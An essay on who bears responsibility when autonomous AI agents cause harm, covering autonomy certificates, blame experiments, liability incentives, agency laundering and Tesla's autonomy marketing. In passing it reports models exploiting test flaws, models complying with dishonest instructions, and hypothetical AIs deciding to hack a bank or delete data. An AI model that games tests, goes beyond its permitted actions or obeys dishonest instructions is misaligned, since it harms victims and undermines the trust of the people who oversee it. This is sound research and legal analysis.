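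### What an autonomy certificate could prove

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes that an independent body issue certificates to developers of agents. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before certifying the agent. Each certificate would apply to an agent with particular tools and instructions in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

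Autonomy certificates could be useful for safety. A bank might refuse to let any agent above Level 4 make payments, and a developer could use a Level 3 certificate as evidence that its agent would consult a person. But a certificate would set a maximum level of autonomy, and an operator who wants less responsibility needs evidence of a minimum. It has to show that the system was autonomous enough that nobody on the operator's side could reasonably have intervened.

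If the bookkeeping agent had a Level 4 certificate, the company couldn't use it to prove that its clerk had little control, because the certificate only sets an upper limit on the agent's autonomy. The agent could still have consulted her about every invoice. Similarly, a device that stops a lorry from exceeding 90 kilometres an hour doesn't prove that the lorry was travelling at 90 when it crashed. A Level 5 certificate would prove even less, since no agent can be above Level 5.

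The certificate might be more useful to the client. A Level 4 agent is supposed to seek approval for consequential actions, and paying $100,000 is surely one. If the agent requested approval and the clerk gave it, she had a formal chance to stop the payment. If the agent didn't request approval, either the certificate was wrong or the company had changed something, and the client could ask for the settings and records that would show which.

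Certifying an agent's minimum autonomy before sale would be difficult, because the deployer can always add supervision. A company could have a clerk confirm each payment at the bank, however independently the agent worked up to that point. Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises in practice, so tests before release can't fully measure it. An operator who claims to have had no control would need evidence from the deployment, such as staffing records, permissions and logs from the time of the payment.

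### Who could manipulate the measures

The party with the best evidence of an agent's autonomy can often influence that evidence. If a court reduced the bookkeeping company's responsibility because its agent took long turns, the company could lengthen them by giving the agent larger batches of invoices. If the court counted approvals, the company could turn them off, and if it counted interruptions, a manager could tell the clerk not to touch the stop button. The records would accurately show a lack of control, but the company would have caused it.

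The company could also change the consultation setting in the agent's code from "always" to "never". A version history might show who changed it and when, which is one reason to measure autonomy by code rather than turn length. But an inspector who sees only the version the company hands over can't tell whether the same code was running when the harm occurred. Some of these settings come from the framework used to build the agent. Cihon and colleagues found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, though one application consistently overrode a default that ran code in a protected environment.

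Makers can affect measured autonomy in other ways. They decide how fast an agent runs, what it asks users to approve by default and how readily it stops to ask a question. Claude Code asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous. That is probably good for safety, but retraining a model could also shorten or lengthen its turns for every customer at once. In Anthropic's study, the company's own model also assigned the autonomy scores, and its researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. An outside expert would have to repeat the scoring on a sample before a court could rely on it. Even then, a deployer might influence the scores by writing instructions that describe the agent as independent when staff review its work.

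The time horizon is the hardest measure for an operator to manipulate, because METR runs the tests without the operator's involvement. Makers have more influence, since they could train a model on similar tasks. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and its reviewers look for runs in which a model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the test. These are sensible protections for a measure of capability, but the time horizon still isn't evidence about supervision.

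Assisted evaluations and certificates depend on an outside body, which helps only if that body chooses the tasks and the pass mark. A developer who chose them could move its agent up or down a level, as the 1,000-invoice example shows. Deployers could also get a certificate for one configuration and use another.

A company could also skew the planted-invoice test. It could warn its clerks that a test was coming to make itself look careful, or give them an impossible number of payments that week to make itself look powerless. An insurer or auditor could reduce both problems by running the test unannounced and comparing the clerk's workload with that of an ordinary month. The result would still measure only her chance of catching a typical forgery, so a court would have to ask separately whether she could have caught the one in the case before it.

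## How people assign blame as autonomy rises

Most people who judge an AI accident, including jurors, form an impression of who was in charge from a story about what a person and a machine did, without seeing a measurement of the system's autonomy. Psychologists have studied how this impression affects blame, mostly by giving groups of readers short invented stories, called vignettes, that differ in some details and comparing their answers.

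These experiments suggest that people tend to blame a user less when an AI system acts more independently, though they rarely excuse the user completely. But in some settings, having an AI system as a partner makes people hold the human more responsible.

### Who chose to hack the bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each story involves a man called Henry Brown, a widely used AI system and the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts, which costs millions of dollars. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame the AI more without blaming Henry less.

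The central experiment had about 160 participants and three versions of the story. In the low-autonomy version, Henry tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In the medium version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank. In the high version, he gives no instruction. He tells the AI that he hopes to fund a political campaign, and it develops its own goal of gaining money and influence.

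Henry's blame averaged 86.7 when he ordered the hack, 49.7 when the AI chose hacking as the means, and 49.4 when it also chose the goal. The AI's blame rose from 47.4 in the first case to 73.7 in the second, and was about the same in the third, at 73.2.

Henry's intentions changed along with the assistant's autonomy, so the large drop isn't purely an effect of autonomy. In one version he orders the hack, while in the other he only asks for money and the assistant commits a crime he didn't want. People would presumably blame him less in the second case even if his assistant were human. Comparing 49.7 with 49.4 is a better test of autonomy, because Henry intends no crime in either version. More autonomy made almost no difference there. With just over 50 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

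Even a man who only talked about his plans received an average blame rating of 49.4. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 35 points, so this average doesn't mean that most people thought he was half to blame.

Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles for 160 new participants, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. In another experiment, with a final sample of 159, they added the AI's developer to the original stories.

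| What happened | Henry's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack, AI carries it out | 86.7 | 47.4 | |
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| AI orders the hack, Henry carries it out | 87.1 | 57.3 | |
| AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack | 93.9 | 25.9 | |
| Henry orders the hack, developer had ignored a known danger | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
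| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

People blamed the human, Henry, more than the AI for doing the same thing. For choosing to hack a bank after a vague request, Henry's blame rating was 93.9 and the AI's was 73.7. For making the vague request, Henry's rating was 49.7 and the AI's was 25.9. These comparisons are less reliable than comparisons within one experiment because the groups were recruited separately and the later group was about seven years older on average. But age alone is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 20 points.

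When Henry had asked only for money, adding a careless developer to the story reduced his blame from 49.7 to 36.4 and hardly changed the AI's. The reduction was barely statistically significant, but it is surprising because this version also has Henry go grocery shopping while the AI works unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. When Henry ordered the hack, the developer's carelessness did not reduce his blame. The developer broke a safety standard in both stories, so we can't tell from these results how people would judge a developer that had taken proper care.

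### Reviewers, supervisors and surgeons

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports a similar decline, using a story about a legal decision. The study analysed answers from 300 adults aged 18 to 35, with 100 reading each version of the story. In every version, a human reviewer and an AI system produce a bad recommendation because they give too little weight to mitigating information.

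With low AI involvement, the software only finds and organises documents. With moderate involvement, it drafts the recommendation, and the reviewer can check the evidence and reject the draft. With high involvement, it does most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looks for obvious procedural errors. Across these three levels, ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

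Liu and Li acknowledge that they varied the AI's function, the reviewer's authority and her opportunities to intervene all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, about two-thirds of the fall came between low and moderate involvement, even though a reviewer given a draft could still reject it. Participants may have excused her partly because the mistake began with the machine, which is a weaker excuse than being unable to stop it. The responsibility score also averages answers about blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors, although a person can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another.

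*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing autonomy by itself. The researchers gave 3,315 US residents a story about harm in medicine or war, and described the AI program, robot or person that caused it as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". When an AI system or robot was completely autonomous, participants held its supervisor less responsible and the other parties connected with it, such as its manufacturer, more responsible. A second survey of 244 people, chosen to resemble the US population, supported the findings.

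This looks like the shift from operator to maker that some people think the law should make. But participants may have excused the supervisor because the phrase "completely autonomous" suggests there was nothing to supervise. If so, the result tells us little about how people would judge a supervisor who had a real chance to intervene and missed it.

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom et al., 2022) found less agreement about who was most responsible. In 2020, it surveyed 2,191 people in 78 countries, who each read five stories about an injured patient and picked the party most responsible. When a major blood vessel was cut while a surgeon operated a robot by remote control, 67.6% chose the surgeon. When a robot performing a cancer operation it had invented couldn't manage a complication, 36.7% chose the manufacturer, 33.4% the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital.

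The share of people who blamed the surgeon didn't fall steadily as autonomy rose between these extremes. In one story, the surgeon makes every decision but a robotic telescope gives her inaccurate information. Here, 69.6% blamed the manufacturer. In another, a robot successfully replaces a patient's hip on a surgeon's recommendation, but the patient ends up in worse pain. The surgeon was again the most common choice, at 45.6%. People seem to have blamed manufacturers for malfunctions and surgeons for doubtful medical advice, so the type of failure may have mattered as much as the robot's autonomy.

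A third of respondents still chose the surgeon when the robot planned and performed everything, which Jamjoom and colleagues link to the moral crumple zone. The surgeon had referred the patient for the operation, though, so she wasn't a complete bystander. Respondents wrote that no one was responsible in only 308 of 10,955 answers, or about 3%, although asking who was "most responsible" may have discouraged this answer. The researchers recruited people through social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages don't represent any country's population.

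### When the teammate is an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in the other direction. It reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Each uses a story in which a bank employee processes loans with a teammate, who is a human colleague for some participants and an AI system for others. An investigation finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants don't learn which teammate caused the mistake, and they assign responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100.

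Participants consistently held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. In the first experiment, 302 people imagined being the employee and rated their own responsibility at an average of 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. In the second, 602 people judged somebody else, and the difference was about 14 points for a serious violation and 11 for a filing error. The difference was 10 points among the 296 people in the third experiment. In the fourth, with 601 people, it was 9 points when they judged another employee and 10 when they judged themselves.

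The result is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and an AI system seems a convenient scapegoat. It is also fairly robust, since it appeared in all four samples. But every story concerned bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand.

Other comparisons between humans and machines give mixed results. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people in one study and 317 in another judged drivers whose mistakes had caused crashes. Overall, participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. The studies compared a machine with the person it replaces, and participants rated only the driver, so the results don't show how people would divide blame between an automated car and someone supervising it. The mistakes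 were also accidents, while Henry chose to hack a bank. That difference may explain why people judged the machine more harshly in the crashes and the human more harshly in the hacking case.

Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, used a game with money at stake instead of a vignette. Forty-eight Japanese adults in their twenties played ten rounds with each of three partners, a human, a robot and a computer. In each round, both players chose whether to ask for more money or give it to the other. A player who asked while the partner gave could earn 100 yen, but if both asked, both lost money.

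The researchers falsely told participants that past players had averaged 500 yen. They programmed every partner to choose in a random order, and everyone earned less than 500 yen. Participants didn't differ significantly in how responsible they held the three partners, or themselves, for the disappointing result. This is weak evidence that the type of partner doesn't matter, since a modest difference might not show up in a sample of 48. The experiment also didn't vary autonomy, but Kawai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim and Hinds that did. In that study, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even if its autonomy didn't directly contribute to the task.

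### How perceived autonomy could explain both results

Nyilasy and colleagues' loan experiments compared an AI system with a human colleague, while Carro and Lagnado, Liu and Li, and Lima and colleagues compared AI systems that had more or less freedom. The results seem to conflict, but both could follow if people blame someone less the more freely her partner, human or AI, seems to act.

Suppose the bookkeeping clerk shares responsibility for a bad payment with one of three partners. If the partner is an agent that follows her exact instructions, it seems to have little freedom, so people might give her 80 points of blame. If the agent chooses its own steps, it seems freer, and her blame might fall to 65. If the partner is a human colleague, who seems freer still, her blame might fall to 50. These invented numbers illustrate how her blame could fall as the agent gains autonomy but remain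 higher than if she worked with a person.

Nyilasy and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. In their second experiment, participants rated the employee's autonomy relative to the teammate's at about 70 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and about 53 when it was human. In their statistical model, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI teammate raised the employee's responsibility. How much of a mind participants saw in the teammate didn't explain the increase. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify their earlier answers.

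None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by comparing an obedient agent, an independent agent and a human colleague in the same story. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found might reverse if the AI had broad delegated authority.

One result fits the explanation poorly. The blame people assigned to Henry stayed near 49 when the AI went from choosing the means to choosing the goal as well. People may already see an AI that decides to commit a crime as free, so further freedom adds little. Or they may mainly blame whoever intended the harm. Carro and Lagnado found signs of this in their first experiment, in which 50 people explained their ratings. About 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foreseeability, and 20% mentioned autonomy.

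Participants knew only what was in the story, so they could respond only to how autonomous the AI appeared. In their last experiment, with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado explained that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the work and a tool that carried it out. Henry made the same innocent request as in the original story and had no less control, but his blame rating was 28.2 instead of 49.7. A technical explanation of how an agent works could therefore make jurors more lenient towards its user without telling them anything relevant about the user's conduct.

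### What happens to the machine's share

Blaming an AI system creates a practical problem, because the system can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* examined what people do with that blame once they learn that the law doesn't let them assign it to the AI. In this preregistered experiment, published in November 2026, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases involving a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

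The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both of their cases, 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors faulted the AI much more often in the manuscript and data cases (40% and 37% of verdicts) than in the kidnapping and weight-loss cases (16% and 10%). The researchers had made the deployer a contributing cause of the harm only in the manuscript and data cases.

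Not all the jurors who blamed the AI thought it was independent. One thought it had some freedom to act on its own, while another said it could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it. For the second juror, blaming the AI was partly a way of blaming the deployer. Jurors who thought the AI systems they used every day had more of a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story.

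The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. If the deployer should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee, the AI's entire share should go to the deployer. For example, a juror who had given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15% should raise the deployer's share to 55% and leave the victim's and user's shares unchanged. But in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI (71 of 97), jurors passed some of its share to the user or the victim.

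But a juror could also keep the other three parties in the same proportions, which gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. One juror with that starting verdict did this. The victim's and the user's shares both rise, but the juror hasn't changed her mind about how they compare with the deployer. If we count only increases larger than this rescaling would produce, blame passed to the user or the victim in 27% of verdicts (26 of 95, leaving out two in which the AI had received all the fault). Another juror with the same starting verdict changed it to 25%, 30% and 45%, which counts as passing blame under either standard.

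The choice between 73% and 27% depends partly on who should be held responsible for the AI. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors changed their view of the people involved, while the 73% figure shows how often the deployer avoided part of the responsibility it arguably should bear. In 40 of the 97 verdicts, the victim's share of fault rose by more than a small margin. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover at most $90,000 if her share were 10%, and at most $75,000 if it were 25%.

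We can't tell from the experiment how much real victims lose in this way. Every participant had a chance to blame the AI first, and no comparison group divided the fault among only the three legal persons from the start. Real verdict forms don't list the AI as a party, so jurors might divide fault differently from participants who had just had to take away the AI's share.

### Whether jurors steer around liability cliffs

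Small changes in how jurors divide fault matter most near a threshold where liability changes sharply. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault recovers nothing. Under joint and several liability, a deployer with 1% of the fault may have to pay the user's share as well. Other American rules put the threshold at 50% or 51%. If jurors adjusted their findings to get the result they wanted, these rules wouldn't work as legislators intended.

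In the last phase of the mock-juror experiment, about two-thirds of the participants learned one of four cliff rules, and the rest learned rules without a cliff. All participants then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed who would owe what. Learning a cliff rule increased the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself.

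Under the cliff rules, jurors crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 verdicts, and nine of those crossings helped the victim. Among jurors who didn't know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 verdicts would have counted as crossings.

Some of the crossings look deliberate. One juror reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to recover something, and repeated almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming, with no basis in the story, that the deployer had led the user to think the data would be safe. None of the jurors who explained a crossing mentioned the money. They may have hidden their motive, or the calculator may have prompted them to reconsider the facts.

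The researchers conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting many jurors to invent fault. The experiment supports this fairly well, because in more than 80% of the verdicts under that rule, the juror had initially assigned the deployer no fault and so had a reason to raise that share if they wanted to help the victim. It was a much weaker test of contributory negligence, since jurors gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range the researchers had defined as close to the cutoff for recovery, in only about a quarter of the relevant verdicts. The proposed rule also wouldn't help a victim to whom jurors had assigned the AI's share of the fault.

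Real juries may respond more strongly to a fault cutoff that bars recovery. The mock-juror paper cites research by Best and Donohue on states where victims with at least 51% of the fault recover nothing. Juries there were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault than juries in states that only reduce the victim's damages. The two groups of states may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the rule changed the verdicts.

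### From vignettes to real juries

Vignettes give readers many facts that lawyers would dispute at a trial. In Henry's story, readers learn that the AI decided to hack the bank "autonomously" and that he never asked it to commit a crime. In court, Henry's lawyer would have to prove this from logs, and the bank's lawyer might argue that he should have known what such a vague request could lead to. Jurors would hear both sides, follow a judge's instructions and discuss the case until they agreed. The participants in these experiments answered alone, usually within minutes, and nobody lost money because of their answers.

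Discussion among jurors could weaken the effect of apparent autonomy if one of them asks who switched the AI agent on, or strengthen it if several already think the agent was in charge. The law could also limit what jurors hear. California's AB 316 rules out the autonomy defence, but jurors could still conclude from other evidence that the agent acted alone.

Nearly all the experiments covered only cases that ended badly, so they can't show whether people would criticise the same user for leaving an agent unsupervised when nothing went wrong. If people wouldn't, some of the blame in these studies may be a reaction to bad luck.

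### Why a common intuition is not yet a justification

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when an AI acted by itself. But Matthias argued that such blame would be unfair, and the number of people who assign it can't show whether he was right. Likewise, even if most people excuse the user of an autonomous agent, a court still needs to know whether she had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame.

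These findings matter more to philosophers who, like Strawson, base responsibility on our practices of blame. But if blame must also be fitting, some of the patterns in these experiments are hard to defend. Explaining that Henry's AI had two parts didn't make him less blameworthy. Having a machine as a teammate didn't make the loan employee's conduct worse, and a victim doesn't become more careless when a juror learns that software can't be at fault.

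People's views about machines also conflict, so a legislature couldn't satisfy all of them at once. Participants in the study by Lima and colleagues wanted to punish AI systems and robots to some extent, giving them an average of 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.41 for humans. Yet on average they doubted that punishment would deter the machines or achieve retribution, and they opposed letting machines own the assets they would need to pay damages.

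The intuition has some support. Participants thought Henry was much less able to foresee the hack when the AI had chosen it, rating his ability at about 42 out of 100 instead of 81. His blame fell along with his apparent knowledge, much as the knowledge condition requires. Lawmakers also have a practical reason to take the intuition into account, because people may not understand or accept a law that departs too far from their sense of who is responsible.

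But this support mostly concerns the person using the system. None of these experiments varied whether an organisation had chosen to remove a human check, as the bookkeeping company did when it let its agent run overnight. People who excuse the sleeping clerk might still blame the manager who decided to run the agent with nobody awake to check it.

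## Whether shifting responsibility rewards making systems look more autonomous

The manager who left the agent running overnight may have had a good reason, such as evidence that her clerks missed most forgeries. But if courts hold a company less responsible when its agent works alone, she also has a financial reason to stop reviewing payments, even if the reviews prevent losses.

### When dropping review saves the company money

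Suppose human review costs the bookkeeping company $2,000 a year and cuts the annual chance that the agent pays $100,000 to a fraudster from 5% to 1%. The expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its chance) then falls from $5,000 a year to $1,000. Review prevents $4,000 of expected losses for $2,000, so it is worth having.

A company that always has to repay the client in full will keep the clerk's review, because review costs the company $3,000 a year ($2,000 for the clerk's time and $1,000 in expected losses), while going without it costs $5,000.

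Now suppose the company pays only 20% of a loss if its agent counts as autonomous, and an agent counts as autonomous when nobody reviews its payments. Without review, the company now expects to pay 20% of $5,000, or $1,000 a year, while review still costs $3,000. The company drops review and saves $2,000, and other people bear $4,000 a year in expected losses.

A smaller discount could also change the company's decision. If the company pays a share s of any loss that happens without review, going without review costs it $5,000 × s. This is less than the $3,000 it pays with review whenever s is below 60%, so below that share the company drops review. In general, the threshold is (c + qL) / pL, where c is the cost of review, L is the loss, and q and p are the chances of the loss with and without review. If review cost only $500, the threshold would be 30%. If it cost $3,500, which is still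 less than the losses it prevents, the threshold would be 90%, and a discount of just over 10% would be enough for the company to drop review.

This calculation assumes that the company knows the chances, cares only about its average costs, and pays for losses whether or not it was careful. It also assumes that the client always discovers the loss and claims. A real company would also worry about losing clients, which might persuade it to keep review at a lower share. But some companies would drop review even under full liability because they couldn't cover the loss. A company with $50,000 to lose faces an expected cost of $2,500 a year with or without review, so one with less than $50,000 saves money by dropping it. Compulsory insurance would help only if the insurer charged more for unreviewed payments.

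### When the maker pays the rest

Suppose the maker has to pay the other 80% when the agent counts as autonomous. If a customer like the bookkeeping company drops review, the maker can then expect to pay $4,000 a year for that customer. It pays nothing for a customer whose agent counts as supervised, so it wants customers' agents to count as supervised.

It can pursue this honestly through its prices. If it charges an extra $4,000 a year for running the agent without review, dropping review again costs the company $5,000, so the company keeps its clerk. Any surcharge above $2,000 would be enough. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally that when parties can bargain easily, who is legally liable has less effect on how they behave.

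But the maker has to know whether the clerk reviews payments. If it can't tell, it has to charge every customer the same, and no customer gains by having a clerk review payments. Since review saves the maker and the company $2,000 a year between them, checking that it happens is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. A maker that hosts the agent can easily see whether each payment waited for approval, but not whether anyone read the invoice.

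More simply, the maker can also state in its terms that a person must approve every payment, while advertising that the system can run overnight, and then point to the terms when something goes wrong.

### Removing oversight and misdescribing it

A discount for autonomy could lead companies to remove oversight, or only to claim that they had. Suppose the bookkeeping company kept its clerk but persuaded a court that the agent had been running alone. Its yearly cost would fall from $3,000 to $2,200, a saving of $800. Actually dropping review would save $2,000 and wouldn't require the company to hide what its clerk does, so operators have a stronger incentive to remove oversight than to pretend they have.

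Makers have more reason to describe an autonomous system as supervised. In the example, a maker that did so successfully would save $4,000 a year for each unreviewed customer. A court might not notice, because the parties control many of the records that show how autonomous a system was.

Companies have removed oversight and exaggerated autonomy, and some people accuse them of pretending that automated decisions were human ones. It is harder to find evidence that they did any of this to reduce their liability.

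### The loophole in agency law

The 20% rule is invented, but agency law could have a similar effect if, as Kolt warns, it let operators avoid liability by failing to control their software.

Kolt also shows that agency law contains a partial answer. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, makes a person liable for harm caused by her own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the missing clerk would count against the bookkeeping company. The loophole exists only if a court considers how much control the company had and ignores why it had so little.

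The Restatement limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable. The limit would make little difference for forged invoices, since the company could easily foresee them.

Modelling AI rules on agency law could create another bad incentive. Agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard, so a similar rule for software would be stricter for a dedicated bookkeeping agent than for a general assistant doing the same work. Kolt worries that large developers would avoid making specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that might make them less safely. A developer could also relabel its bookkeeping agent as a general assistant to avoid the stricter standard.

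Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, because the agents are software and don't respond to incentives and penalties as people do. They instead use agency law to identify the harms that engineers should prevent. This avoids the loophole, but courts would still need another rule to decide who pays when an agent causes harm anyway.

These arguments concern what operators would do under a particular rule, and they include no reported case of an operator giving up control to exploit it.

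### Agency laundering

A company can also use a machine to avoid explaining itself, even if doing so saves it nothing in damages. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to money laundering, in which criminals hide illegal cash among the takings of a lawful business. They say that someone launders her agency when all of these conditions hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
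2. She ensures that another person, thing or process helps to cause what happens there.
3. She presents it, openly or by implication, as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures her own part in causing the outcome.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for events she is responsible for.

They illustrate this with the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. The last condition separates her from a colleague who appoints a committee because he believes in democratic government, even though he can predict the result. He only has to explain why he appointed the committee, and he can do so truthfully.

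Their main real-world example is Facebook. In 2017, journalists at ProPublica found that they could aim advertisements at an antisemitic category with more than 2,200 members, which Facebook's software had generated from users' profiles. The software rated this audience too small and suggested other groups to add. Facebook approved their advertisement with minor changes. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, later said that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

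Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true but don't think it was an adequate answer. Facebook had chosen to let the system run with little supervision, and people were entitled to ask why. Facebook's promise to fix the problem also showed that it was within the company's control.

Facebook is a real example of a company doing without human oversight, but Rubel and colleagues say it did so for commercial reasons, to sell advertising while employing as few people as possible to check it. They don't argue that Facebook automated ad approval to reduce its legal liability.

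Using an algorithm to influence people isn't by itself laundering. Rubel and colleagues discuss two ways Uber has kept its drivers working. The app reminded drivers that they were close to an earnings goal, and Uber openly said that such reminders were meant to keep them driving, so this wasn't laundering. The app also urged drivers to work when it predicted higher "surge" prices, which didn't always materialise. Uber's chief executive said the market set these prices, although Uber had defined the surge periods and used them to attract drivers. Rubel and colleagues think this probably was laundering.

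The same distinction applies to the bookkeeping company. If the client asks why $100,000 left its account and the company replies only that a highly accurate AI system approved the payment, that would be laundering, because the answer leaves out the company's decision to stop reviewing payments. If the company says it stopped reviewing them to save $2,000 a year, the client may be furious, but the answer is honest. Changing who pays for the loss can't prevent laundering by itself, since a company can repay the full amount and still not explain why the loss happened.

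### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them, even if the law does not reduce their responsibility. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using tasks in which people could earn more by cheating. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers.

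When participants reported die rolls themselves, 5% cheated, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with members of the research team. Others had a machine report for them. Depending on the experiment, they gave it explicit rules, chose examples for it to learn from, or set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Of those who set a goal, 12–16% stayed honest, according to Particle.news' *Delegating to AI Makes People Less Honest, Nature Study Finds*.

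The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that requests for cheating rose when people could get the machine to cheat without telling it what to do. This happened whether delegation was voluntary or compulsory, so the rise can't be explained simply by dishonest people choosing to delegate.

A machine also has more freedom when people give it a goal than when they give it rules, so these results support the worry that people will use a machine's autonomy to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. But the participants cheated for money, not for lower liability, and the researchers decided how each group could instruct its machine. The experiments therefore can't show that people choose more autonomous systems to escape responsibility. They do suggest that reducing people's legal liability when they use such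 systems would add to an existing temptation.

Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human helpers. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But the humans were much more likely to refuse. They fully complied with blatantly dishonest instructions only about 25–40% of the time, while the language models usually complied. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating made the models comply less, but usually didn't stop them completely. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a company that replaces its clerks with an agent could lose people who would have refused dishonest instructions, as well as people who would have caught mistakes.

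### Autonowashing and Tesla's marketing

Companies sometimes exaggerate how autonomous their products are. Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, named this practice in *Autonowashing* (2020). She modelled the word on "greenwashing" and used it for misleading claims about how much human supervision a system needs. Her main concern was safety, since people who overestimate a car's abilities may stop watching the road. Guidehouse Insights, a consultancy, attributes the practice to companies wanting their products to seem more advanced than they are. This sales motive would exist under any liability rule.

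Tesla is the best-known example. From May 2021, its website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but drivers had to supervise it constantly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles began proceedings in November 2023 and found in December 2025 that the names were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

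An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name at issue to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it avoided any suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, as the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports.

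Tesla has sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the department had no evidence that consumers were actually confused, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla says in its filing that buyers and drivers couldn't avoid repeated warnings that the cars weren't autonomous.

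Buyers have had less success than the regulator so far. A group in California alleges that Tesla misled them into paying extra for self-driving software that their cars' hardware couldn't support. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue as a class because they couldn't show that all of them had seen Tesla's claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have asked the full court to intervene, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

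Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla is moving away from the "Full Self-Driving" name in Europe to help win approval for the system.

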